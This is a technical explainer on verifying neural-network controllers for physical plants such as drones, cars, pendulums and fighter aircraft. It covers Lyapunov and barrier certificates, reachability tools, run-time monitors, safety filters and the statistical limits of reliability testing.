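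Verifiers like α,β-CROWN work on a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. It isn't enough for V to fall everywhere in the box, because the next step might take the state outside, where nobody has checked. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a threshold ρ and check that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

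- V(x) is at least ρ.
- V falls by the required amount at the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

Every state in the box with V below ρ then belongs to the region of attraction. The verifier repeats the check with different values of ρ to find the largest that passes.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified only the largest region of the form V < c that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the box is a square, V is the sum of the squared variables, and every state in the box returns to the target. The earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of its area. With six variables, the corresponding ball would fill 8% of the box.

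### When the model omits a force

These conditions contain f, so the result holds for the modelled plant. To see what happens when the model omits a force, suppose that

dx/dt = −kx + e(x)

Here x is the deviation from the target, −kx is the effect of the controller, and e is everything the model lacks. The engineer assumes that |e| is never larger than ε. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt = x(−kx + e) ≤ −|x| (k|x| − ε)

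V therefore falls whenever |x| exceeds ε/k. With k = 2 and ε = 0.5, the state ends within 0.25 of the target. If the true ε is 2, the guaranteed bound is 1, and a constant e of 2 would hold the state at 1. The algebra is correct in both cases, but the 0.25 guarantee is valid only if the unmodelled effects stay within the assumed bound of 0.5.

The landing drone's velocity error obeys an equation of this form, where e is the error in the network's force prediction divided by the drone's mass. For a drone of 1.47 kg, an ε of 0.5 m/s² means the force prediction can be wrong by up to 0.74 N. If k is 2 per second, the velocity error settles to within 0.25 m/s. The proof uses only one fact about the network, its largest prediction error.

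A higher gain reduces the effect of the error. With k = 8, the state ends within 0.25 even if ε is 2. But if the command also acts 0.2 seconds late, a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The engineer therefore has to bound the dynamics the model omits, such as this delay, as well as the force it omits.

Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, derive a bound with the same structure for a predictive controller that a network later imitates. The controller linearises the plant again at every step, and the tracking error ends within

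σ = 3√λ δ / θ

where δ is the largest linearisation error, θ the rate at which the controller makes V fall, and λ the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that defines V. A larger θ tightens the bound, but they found that the optimisation can become numerically unreliable. They assume that the plant's equations are known, so δ doesn't cover a force that those equations omit.

### Barrier certificates

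Sometimes an engineer only needs to know that the plant never enters an unsafe state, whether or not it returns to a target. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that draws a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
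2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. ∇B · f < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The third condition means that B is falling at every point of the boundary. The plant therefore can't reach an unsafe state, because it would have to cross the boundary while B was rising or constant. This holds for all time, provided the state stays in the region where the engineer checked the conditions, and proving it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

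In the example with k = 2 and ε = 0.5, suppose that the state starts within 0.2 of the target and that anything beyond 0.3 is unsafe. The function B = x² − 0.09 is zero at a distance of 0.3, where its rate of change is at most 2 × 0.3 × (−0.6 + 0.5) = −0.06, so the state cannot cross that boundary. If ε is 2, the rate can be as high as +0.84, and B is no longer a valid certificate.

### Reachable sets

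An engineer can also calculate where the plant could go. Let R₀ be the set of possible starting states. At each step the verifier computes a set that contains every possible next state:

R_{k+1} ⊇ { f(x, π(x)) : x in R_k }

If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the loop is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed. The exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so verifiers enclose them in simpler, larger shapes.

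The excess can grow quickly. For example, if the plant x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k starts between −1 and 1 under the control law u = −0.5x, its deviation halves at every step. But a verifier that records only the ranges of x and u adds the range ±1 to the range ±0.5 and computes ±1.5 for the next state. After ten steps its range is ±58, whereas the true range is ±0.001. A better verifier keeps u as a formula in x, so that the two terms partly cancel. With a real network the formula is only approximate, so some excess remains at every step. Splitting the starting set reduces the excess, but each piece needs its own calculation.

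### Treating the network as a bounded non-linearity

Robust control offers a way to avoid following the network's exact output. Let p be the input to a non-linear function and q its output. The function lies in the *sector* from α to β if

(q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0

for every p, so that its graph stays between two straight lines through the origin. An engineer can then prove stability for every function in the sector, including the network.

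For the plant dx/dt = x − q, where q is the output of a network with input x, suppose the network lies in a sector with α = 1.5. Then V = x²/2 falls at a rate of at least 0.5x², and the plant returns to zero. The engineer needs no other information about the weights. The earlier network that copied u = −2x closely but was flat at zero fails this test because its α is 0. Like Kretchmar's analysis of a learning controller, the proof can be too conservative.

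*Integral quadratic constraints* extend the idea by requiring such an inequality to hold for a total over time:

∫₀ᵀ (q − αp)(βp − q) dt ≥ 0 for every T

Other constraints of this type describe delays and missing dynamics, so one calculation can include the network and the uncertain parts of the plant. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, apply the method to networks that are already trained. They compare the uncertain loop with a trusted reference loop and bound how far the two outputs can separate. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the network's outputs at two states equals its slope somewhere between them times the distance between the states:

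π(x) − π(x̂) = ∇π(c) · (x − x̂)

The network can therefore enter the analysis as a gain that varies within known limits. One of their measures is the largest deviation between the actual output y and the reference output ŷ, relative to the size of the disturbance d and of the reference motion x̂:

max |y − ŷ| / √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²) < σ

Here ‖·‖² is the squared size of a signal summed over time. If the output is measured in metres, σ is 0.2 and the square root equals 5, the output stays within 1 metre of the reference. A reference path that keeps 3 metres from an obstacle then guarantees a clearance of 2 metres. Unlike a region of attraction, this bound covers the whole motion, not only where it ends. Zenati and Aouf demonstrate the method on a single-link robot arm and an Apollo-type lander, whose aerodynamic forces come from Martian atmospheric data. The engineer still has to state how large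 the delays and unmodelled dynamics can be.

### Training the controller together with its proof

A network that nobody designed for verification may have no certificate that anyone can find. Researchers therefore often train the controller and the certificate together:

1. Propose a controller π and a function V or B, usually with a network for each.
2. Search for counterexamples, which are states where the conditions fail.
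3. Retrain both networks on the counterexamples, and repeat until the search finds no more.
4. Run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a violation, return to step 3.

Only the last step proves anything. A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one.

Zhao and colleagues trained a controller with 5 hidden units and a barrier function with 10 for a car that follows a straight line at constant speed. They sampled states from the whole region, trained both networks until no sample violated a condition, and then checked the conditions with a general-purpose solver. The resulting controllers usually respected the safety limits but could be poor at stabilising the car. A barrier certificate doesn't require stability, so they added stability to the training objective separately.

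Yang and colleagues made the search much cheaper. Earlier groups had run a full verifier to find each batch of counterexamples. Yang and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the violation uphill from many random states and saved the verifier for the end. They also built the networks so that some conditions hold automatically. The controller's command is

u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*

cut off at the actuator's limits, where x* is the target and u* the command that holds the plant there. At the target, the controller therefore gives exactly the right command whatever the weights are. If the model is correct, this removes the small lasting error at the target that the learned policies for drones and tokamaks often had.

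Their pendulum motor could deliver only a third of gravity's largest torque, which is weaker than the motor in the earlier swing-up example. The verification times rise steeply with the number of variables:

| System | What the controller measures | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle and speed | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 94 seconds |
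| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | Full state (6 variables) | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | Six laser distance readings | 8.9 hours |

When the controller can't measure the full state, a second network estimates it. The proof must then also cover the estimation errors, which is why the last problem has eight variables. Yang and colleagues describe their results as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers with incomplete measurements. However, they call the dimensions moderate, and their proofs allow for uncertainty only in the starting state. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* reports that the team left disturbances such as wind gusts to future work.

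### Results from the 2026 competition

The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report had four tools and twelve benchmark problems. All the tools computed reachable sets and ran on the same server. The table shows results from three of the tools. "Undecided" means the tool found neither a proof nor a violation.

| Task | Plant variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
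| Car keeping its distance from another | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Same robot, training for verification | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
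| Simple airplane | 12 | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

No controller in the competition had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The proofs also cover short periods, at most 20 seconds. The number of plant variables doesn't predict the difficulty by itself, since two tools solved the quadrotor problem but none solved the docking problem, which has only four variables and a linear plant.

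Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its speed limit, which rises with distance and involves square roots. Another reason may be that the spacecraft can start very close to that limit. At the worst starting corner, it moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403, so overestimating its speed by 2% is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting velocities were half as large. For the quadrotor, it succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

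Training can make a controller much easier to verify. For the second obstacle-avoiding robot, the designers trained the network on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified this network in 2 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the ordinary one.

A result can also depend on how the tool models the timing of the controller's updates. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a single-pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and it found a violation with the same network and pendulum. An engineer therefore has to include the real update rate in the model, even when the controller is fast.

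The verifier can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier group's program skipped parts of the region for a six-variable aircraft, and that the corrected program could not complete the proof. The network competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers model exact arithmetic, whereas processors round numbers, so a result very close to a limit may change with the hardware or software.

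### Small systems and assumed equations

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover small systems with assumed equations. Network size is often the lesser problem, since RAPTOR and the first EXL-50U tokamak policy are smaller than some of the competition's networks. The plant is harder to handle because the verifier has to track many variables through hundreds of steps.

The assumed equations are a more serious weakness. The competition's quadrotor model omits air drag, wind, ground effect and motor lag. The airplane's controller sets the forces on the aircraft directly, so the modelled airplane cannot stall. Without such effects, a classical controller would probably have worked too.

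A proof can include bounded uncertainty. Zenati and Aouf include delays and missing dynamics, and the error-bound example includes a missing force. The uncertainty is sometimes very small. One competition problem, a simple car model, adds an unknown acceleration of at most 0.0001, and JuliaReach treats it as constant over time. Larger and faster disturbances widen the reachable sets, so the tool is more likely to finish without proving or disproving the property.

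Verification finds design errors even when the model is incomplete. In the airplane benchmark, a violation occurs within 0.7 seconds if every variable starts at its highest value, which is one corner of the set of starting states. The "more robust" of two double-pendulum controllers also broke its requirement from a corner, although that requirement was stricter than the other controller's. The verification tools found these violations in seconds. Random tests can miss corners because, with six uncertain variables, only one random start in a million lies in the top tenth of every range. A failure in a simplified model needs to be explained before anyone tries the controller on the machine.

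### Estimating the bound from data

If a proof is to cover the machine, the engineer needs a value for ε, which measurements can help to supply. Suppose an engineer measures e at points 0.1 apart, for x from −1 to 1. The largest value is 0.3, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.05. Suppose also that e cannot change by more than 2 for each unit of x. No state is more than 0.05 from a measured point, so

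|e| ≤ 0.3 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.45

This supports the assumed ε of 0.5. With k = 2, V falls everywhere between 0.25 and 1, so a plant that starts within the measured range stays there, and the data that justify the proof continue to apply.

The weak point is the slope limit of 2. The measurements cannot establish it, because they would miss a narrow peak between two points. Spectral normalisation limits the slope of the network's prediction, but engineers have to derive a limit on the slope of the real force from physics. A grid with the same spacing would also require about 7 × 10¹⁵ measurements for a plant with twelve variables.

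A statistical bound needs fewer measurements but gives a weaker guarantee. If none of 10,000 independent measurements exceeds ε, the engineer can be 95% confident that ε is exceeded less than 0.03% of the time. For a controller that updates 100 times per second, this still allows one exceedance every 33 seconds on average, while a Lyapunov proof requires that there be none. Successive measurements from one flight are also not independent, so the real confidence is lower.

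Both methods assume that e depends on the measured state in service as it did during the measurements. Wind, temperature and wear can change e while x stays the same. For example, data collected only in dry summer air provide no bound for a rotor with ice on it. If ice pushes the error above ε, the guarantee no longer holds, but the controller will keep issuing commands as before.

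## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

If a safety proof stops applying in service, a separate program that monitors the plant can still override the controller before the plant exceeds a safety limit. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. It allows a machine to use a network that nobody has proved safe, because the safety argument then depends on the monitor and a backup controller.

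### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally sets the commands. A simpler controller that engineers trust is the backup, and a switching rule determines which controller is used. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots, with switching thresholds calibrated by tests.

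A backup is useful only if it can still recover from the state in which it takes over. Let R be the set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. At each update, the monitor passes on the network's command u only if

F(x, u) ∈ R

where F(x, u) is the state that the plant will reach by the next update. If disturbances make several next states possible, all of them must lie in R. Otherwise the backup takes over. A plant that starts in R then stays there whatever the network does, even if it outputs random numbers. If engineers have a Lyapunov function V for the backup, they can use a region in which V is below some threshold as R, provided that the region contains no unsafe states.

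The pendulum with the weak motor shows why the monitor has to check speeds as well as angles. Released at rest, the pendulum recovers from leans of less than 30 degrees. But if it leans 10 degrees and is falling at more than about 60 degrees per second, full torque cannot stop it before 30 degrees, where gravity overpowers the motor. At a lean of 20 degrees, the limit is about 30 degrees per second. A monitor that switched to the backup controller at 25 degrees regardless of speed would often switch too late.

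### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a network drives the car of the earlier braking example at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds. At speed v, with delay t and braking b, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b)

The delay adds 2 metres to the 25 metres of braking, so the backup must take over at least 27 metres before the obstacle. If the road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 52 metres to stop, including the delay. If the backup takes over at 27 metres, the car has 25 metres left when braking starts and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s.

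The monitor and the backup both worked as designed in this crash. The guard also relies on a model, though a much smaller one than a full model of the car. It uses only a speed, a distance, a delay and a braking limit, with no engine curve or network weights. Engineers can examine these four numbers far more thoroughly than thousands of weights, but an error in one of them can still make the guard fail.

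The switching distance therefore needs margins for measurement error and the delay between checks. If the speed reading can be 0.5 m/s too low, the distance reading 1 metre too high, and the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the switching distance rises from 27 to about 31 metres. Designing for a slippery road restricts the car much more, as it does in robust MPC. If the guard is always set for braking at 4 m/s², the car needs at least 52 metres of clear road ahead whenever it travels at 20 m/s. A sensor that detected the slippery surface would allow a shorter distance on dry roads, but the guard would then depend on that sensor too.

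### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor replaces the network's whole command at once. A *safety filter* instead changes the command as little as possible. It uses a barrier function B, which is negative or zero in the states the plant may occupy and positive in unsafe ones. For a plant whose equation is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves this problem at every update:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖²

subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αB(x)

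with u within the actuators' limits

Here u_net is the network's command. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which B changes. B is strongly negative well inside the safe region, so the right side is large and the network's command usually passes unchanged. At the boundary the right side is zero, so B cannot rise further. The constant α sets how quickly the plant may approach the boundary. Because the constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, a computer can usually solve the problem within milliseconds.

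For the car, let s be the distance to the obstacle and u the acceleration. A suitable barrier function is the stopping distance minus the distance available, B = v²/16 − s. Leaving out the delay, the constraint becomes

u ≤ −8 + 8α(s − v²/16)/v

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Largest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 60 | +6 |
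| 45 | 0 |
| 40 | −2 |
| 30 | −6 |
| 25 | −8 |

With α = 1, the filter starts to brake gently at 45 metres if the network commands a constant speed. With α = 4, it starts at 30 metres and brakes harder. On the slippery road the car still crashes with α = 1, but at about 10 m/s instead of 14, because the filter starts braking earlier.

Recoverability matters here too, and the choice of B must account for it. An engineer who only wanted to keep the car at least 5 metres from the obstacle might choose B = 5 − s. The constraint would then not depend on the command, because braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only later. If the car reached the boundary at speed, no command could satisfy the constraint. A barrier certificate proves that one particular controller is safe, but a filter needs a *control barrier function*, for which at least one permitted command satisfies the constraint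 in every state where B is zero or negative.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check whether the network's inputs resemble its training data. This is usually called *out-of-distribution detection*. A simple version measures the distance of an input x from the training average μ, scaled by the spread and correlation of the training data in the matrix Σ:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In still air, for example, a drone leans further forward the faster it flies. Suppose the correlation between lean and speed in the training data is 0.9. A reading in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a D of 1.5, which is ordinary. If speed is just as high but the drone leans backwards, 1.5 standard deviations below the average lean, D is 6.7. Each value is within its normal range, but the combination is rare, perhaps because the drone is braking hard or has met a strong tailwind.

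Such an alarm measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. A drone may be safe in a state it never encountered in training, while the car approaching its obstacle on a slippery road may produce familiar inputs, because its speed and distance are ordinary and no input measures the road's grip. The alarm also doesn't supply a command or prove that recovery is still possible. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, but the engineer must still provide a backup that can act on the report.

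A *residual check* compares the model's predicted motion with the measured motion, and is often better at detecting a changed plant. In the earlier example, the proof relies on the assumption that the missing force e never exceeds 0.5 in the equation dx/dt = −kx + e. A monitor can estimate e as dx/dt + kx and raise an alarm when it passes 0.5. Ice on a rotor could trigger this alarm even if every input to the network looked normal. But the alarm comes only after the error has affected the motion, so the backup needs enough margin to recover from that point.

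### Needless interventions and shared faults

False alarms add up quickly when a monitor checks many times a second. With ten checks per second and one false alarm in a million checks, a car brakes without reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day would together do so about 36 times a day. Sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous, so engineers cannot make a monitor safer simply by making it more sensitive.

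The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it uses the same threshold to switch to the backup and to switch back, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The earlier mass-on-a-spring example showed that switching between two stable settings can make the motion grow. Engineers therefore usually return control only when the plant is well inside the recoverable region, or after a minimum time.

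A monitor cannot correct a measurement that it shares with the network. If the radar overstates the distance by 10 metres, the guard in the braking example acts 17 metres before the obstacle, and the car hits it at nearly 13 m/s. A second sensor helps if its faults are independent of the first sensor's. If each sensor fails on one trip in a thousand, independent failures would coincide on one trip in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors on one trip in ten thousand, joint failures are about a hundred times as common. A radar and a camera are less likely to share a fault than two cameras, though a loss of electrical power could still disable both. On the X-15, one electrical disturbance affected several systems.

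### Plants that cannot simply stop

The braking backup has an easy task because a stationary car is usually safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might hold a level turn until a pilot or another program can plan a landing, which is safe only while the fuel lasts. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6% of its full power as heat just after shutdown, so it needs continued cooling. For systems like these, the engineer has to show that the backup can complete every step needed to reach and maintain a safe state, including the landing or the cooling.

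Some manoeuvres pass through states in which no backup can hold the machine still. A legged robot halfway through a jump cannot return to its starting point, so a guard must either check the landing before take-off or forbid the jump. The weak pendulum motor cannot hold the pendulum at 90 degrees. If the pendulum can safely fall and hang down, a backup can let it fall. Otherwise, a guard must forbid the swing-up.

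A guard limits a network's advantage because it has to reserve some thrust for recovery, and learned policies did best in racing and other tasks that use nearly all of the available thrust. If the backup is a cautious classical controller that can recover only from a small region of states, the network must stay within that region too. A better backup, or one that plans a recovery path for the current state, restricts the network less but takes more work to verify.

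### Checking and repairing certificates in operation

Proving a barrier certificate for every state in advance can take hours, although the plant will visit only a small part of the state space. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only the part the plant could soon reach. At each step, the monitor computes a cone of possible future states from the current state and the largest commands the actuators can carry out. It does not need access to the network that controls the plant. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions near the boundary inside the cone. A failed check triggers a warning, which can activate a backup controller.

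Suppose the monitor receives a measurement every ε seconds, and the backup needs h seconds to bring the plant to safety. Each check must then cover the next 2ε + h seconds, because one interval can pass during the check and another before the next result arrives. With a measurement every 0.1 seconds and a backup that needs 5 seconds, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. For one barrier network with eight layers of 16 units, verifying the whole state space did not finish within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so an engineer would also need to know the longest time a check could take.

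A larger barrier network had failed full verification. With this network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The monitor finds more faults in the certificate with a longer horizon, but many of the runs with warnings might never have become unsafe, since the cone includes commands that the controller would not have chosen. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a warning can still come too late when the plant is already close to the boundary. The monitor also relies on a model of the satellite's motion, so unmodelled forces can take the satellite outside the cone.

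If the problem is a new obstacle that stays in place, repairing the certificate can be better than overriding the controller again and again. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the obstacle and leave the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first keep the early layers of the certificate network and recalculate only the weights of the last layer:

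B_new(x) = w · φ(x)

Because φ is fixed, the barrier conditions are linear in w, and a standard optimisation program can solve them on a grid of states. Added margins cover the states between grid points. If no w satisfies the conditions, the program adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. A final check covers the crossings into and out of the box.

In four simulated benchmarks, repairs for the first new obstacle took 50 to 932 seconds. By the third obstacle, they took 11 to 86 seconds because the program could reuse an earlier repair. Retraining everything for the first obstacle took 1,114 to 1,516 seconds in three of the benchmarks and failed to finish within two hours in the fourth.

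Lv and colleagues also compared repair with *shielding*, in which a guard overrides unsafe commands as they arise. In one benchmark with one new obstacle, shielding used 270 seconds of computing over 200 runs, while a single repair took 68 seconds. At that rate, shielding uses more computing than a repair after about 50 runs. With three obstacles, shielding intervened 1,354 times and 97% of the runs succeeded, compared with 100% of the runs with repaired certificates. Repair therefore suits robots that repeatedly pass the same obstacle, as in a mine or on an inspection route.

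The slowest repair took 932 seconds and was for a pendulum, which falls over within seconds. A real machine would need a safe place to wait during the repair, and a guard to get it there. The repair also assumes that the equations of motion are still correct and that perception software has found the whole obstacle. It can therefore handle a new rock on a mine road, but not ice that changes how the vehicle brakes.

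### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16s since 2014, with the human pilot as the controller being monitored. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft will soon be unable to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a steep turn.

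An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 metres of height every second. If it takes 2 seconds to roll upright and then pulls 5 g, it needs about 330 metres to level off. A system that took over at 1,000 metres would be safer but would interrupt many deliberate low passes, and pilots might switch it off. The designers therefore made the system wait until almost the last moment, which requires an accurate map and a good model of the pull-up.

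ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a standard practice for aircraft based on the general pattern. It pairs a complex function, which may be a neural network, with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions. Developers can concentrate their most rigorous work on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, though regulators still have to accept the result.

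### The X-62A and VENOM flights of 2026

The X-62A is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests autonomous flight. In April 2026, an AI agent on board intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits set by its operators. Ryan gives no figures for how often the rules intervened or whether they did so correctly. A pilot was also aboard and could take over (New Atlas, *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*).

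The second group of aircraft belongs to VENOM, a programme run by the Air Force and the US defence research agency DARPA that converts standard F-16s into test aircraft for AI. According to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (DVIDS, 2026), the modified jets first flew in June to check the new equipment, and an AI agent controlled one in flight in July. DARPA (2026) reports that a switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control, and that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

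The clearest account of what the agents commanded concerns the dogfights that the X-62A flew in an earlier DARPA programme. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, writes that those agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. An F-16 does not reliably return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so its flight control system stabilises it and treats the pilot's stick movements as requests. On a standard F-16, an agent using these controls would therefore leave classical control laws to move the control surfaces. The laws beneath the X-62A's agent may differ, because the aircraft can imitate others using a simulation system and a model-following algorithm (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*).

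The published accounts of the 2026 flights are less specific. DARPA's announcement doesn't list the VENOM agent's commands or name the control laws beneath it. The F-16's ordinary flight control laws probably still stabilised the aircraft, since the core software was unchanged. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the X-62A's agent as piloting the jet into position, which could mean stick movements or higher-level commands, such as a heading and a turn rate. None of these flights is therefore evidence that a network can safely stabilise a fighter by itself.

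A pilot who can switch off the neural-network controller and take over is a flexible but slow backup. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft in the earlier dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting, which leaves a pilot hardly any time to notice an error, take control and turn away. At such distances, safety has to come from automatic limits and flight paths that keep the aircraft apart, while the pilot handles slower problems.

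The team behind the dogfights made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. VENOM left the core software alone, so much of the evidence that engineers have gathered about the F-16's control laws still applies. But that evidence was gathered with human pilots, and a network can reverse its commands many times a second, as the drone policy trained without realistic motors apparently learned to do. Engineers who put an agent above a trusted control law therefore need to limit how fast the agent's commands can change, or check that the law still works with commands no pilot would give.

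## What testing can show when the model is incomplete

An engineer can test how a controller handles unusual commands or weather by running it under those conditions and counting the failures. A trial on the real plant includes the forces that the model omits, but it covers only the conditions during the trial. The count also means little until someone has defined a failure.

### Hazards and operating conditions

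A *hazard analysis* lists the events that must not happen, traces their possible causes, and sets a maximum rate for each event according to the harm it would do. For large passenger aircraft, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, is one per billion flight hours. A network can give a dangerous command while everything works as designed, so the analysis must cover commands as well as broken parts. Engineers work backwards from the crash to the commands that would cause it, such as full nose-down at a height of 100 metres, and testers count those commands as failures.

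The *operational design domain* is the stated range of conditions to which a safety claim applies, for example winds up to 10 m/s, no ice and payloads up to 2 kg. A narrower domain takes less testing, but the operator must be able to tell when the machine has left it. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), shows how much domains differ. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five numbers with exact limits, and according to the report, this domain is small enough to check completely. For a network that detects cars and pedestrians, the domain includes everything that can happen on a road, and the report doesn't describe it in detail.

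### How many failure-free hours are enough

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λn is about 3, so after n failure-free hours an engineer can be 95% confident that

λ < 3/n

For a small number of trials the exact formula differs slightly, and the table uses it for the first two rows:

| Trials without the failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
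|---|---|
| 10 drone races | 26% per race |
| 64 flights | 4.6% per flight |
| 1,000 hours | One per 330 hours |
| 1 million hours (114 years) | One per 330,000 hours |
| 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | One per billion hours |

The first row applies to the improved predictive controller for racing drones, which never crashed in ten runs. The second row applies to the X-15 with the adaptive controller, which made 64 flights before the fatal one. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the last row would need 4.7 billion hours.

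The formula also requires the test hours to be representative of conditions in service. If testers keep a drone on the ground whenever ice is likely, a controller that always fails in ice can pass any number of test hours.

### The argument of Butler and Finelli

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used this arithmetic to argue generally that proving very high reliability by testing is infeasible. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. They wrote about ordinary programs, but they treated the software as a black box, so the calculation applies equally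 to a network.

Developers normally fix each fault they find and test again, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend of improvement could replace the missing hours of testing. They used published data on six programs. In one, repairs cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. At ten inputs per second, the target was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

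Testing cannot show that such software is safe enough, but this does not mean that the software is unsafe. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only claims of relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. In a Bayesian calculation, this knowledge can count as T₀ extra failure-free hours, and the bound becomes 3/(T₀ + n). Suppose a fleet with a similar controller has flown 100 million hours without the failure, and engineers accept half of those hours as relevant. They would still need 2.95 billion hours of failure-free testing. With no earlier evidence, the same calculation gives only a 50% chance that n failure-free hours will be followed by another n hours without a failure.

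Redundancy can greatly reduce the calculated failure rate, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each program is wrong once in a million executions and their errors are independent, the system fails in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions. At one execution per second, this is about one failure per 100 million hours. Testers can check that each program's error rate is one in a million, but they cannot check independence to the same degree. Without independence, the chance of system failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

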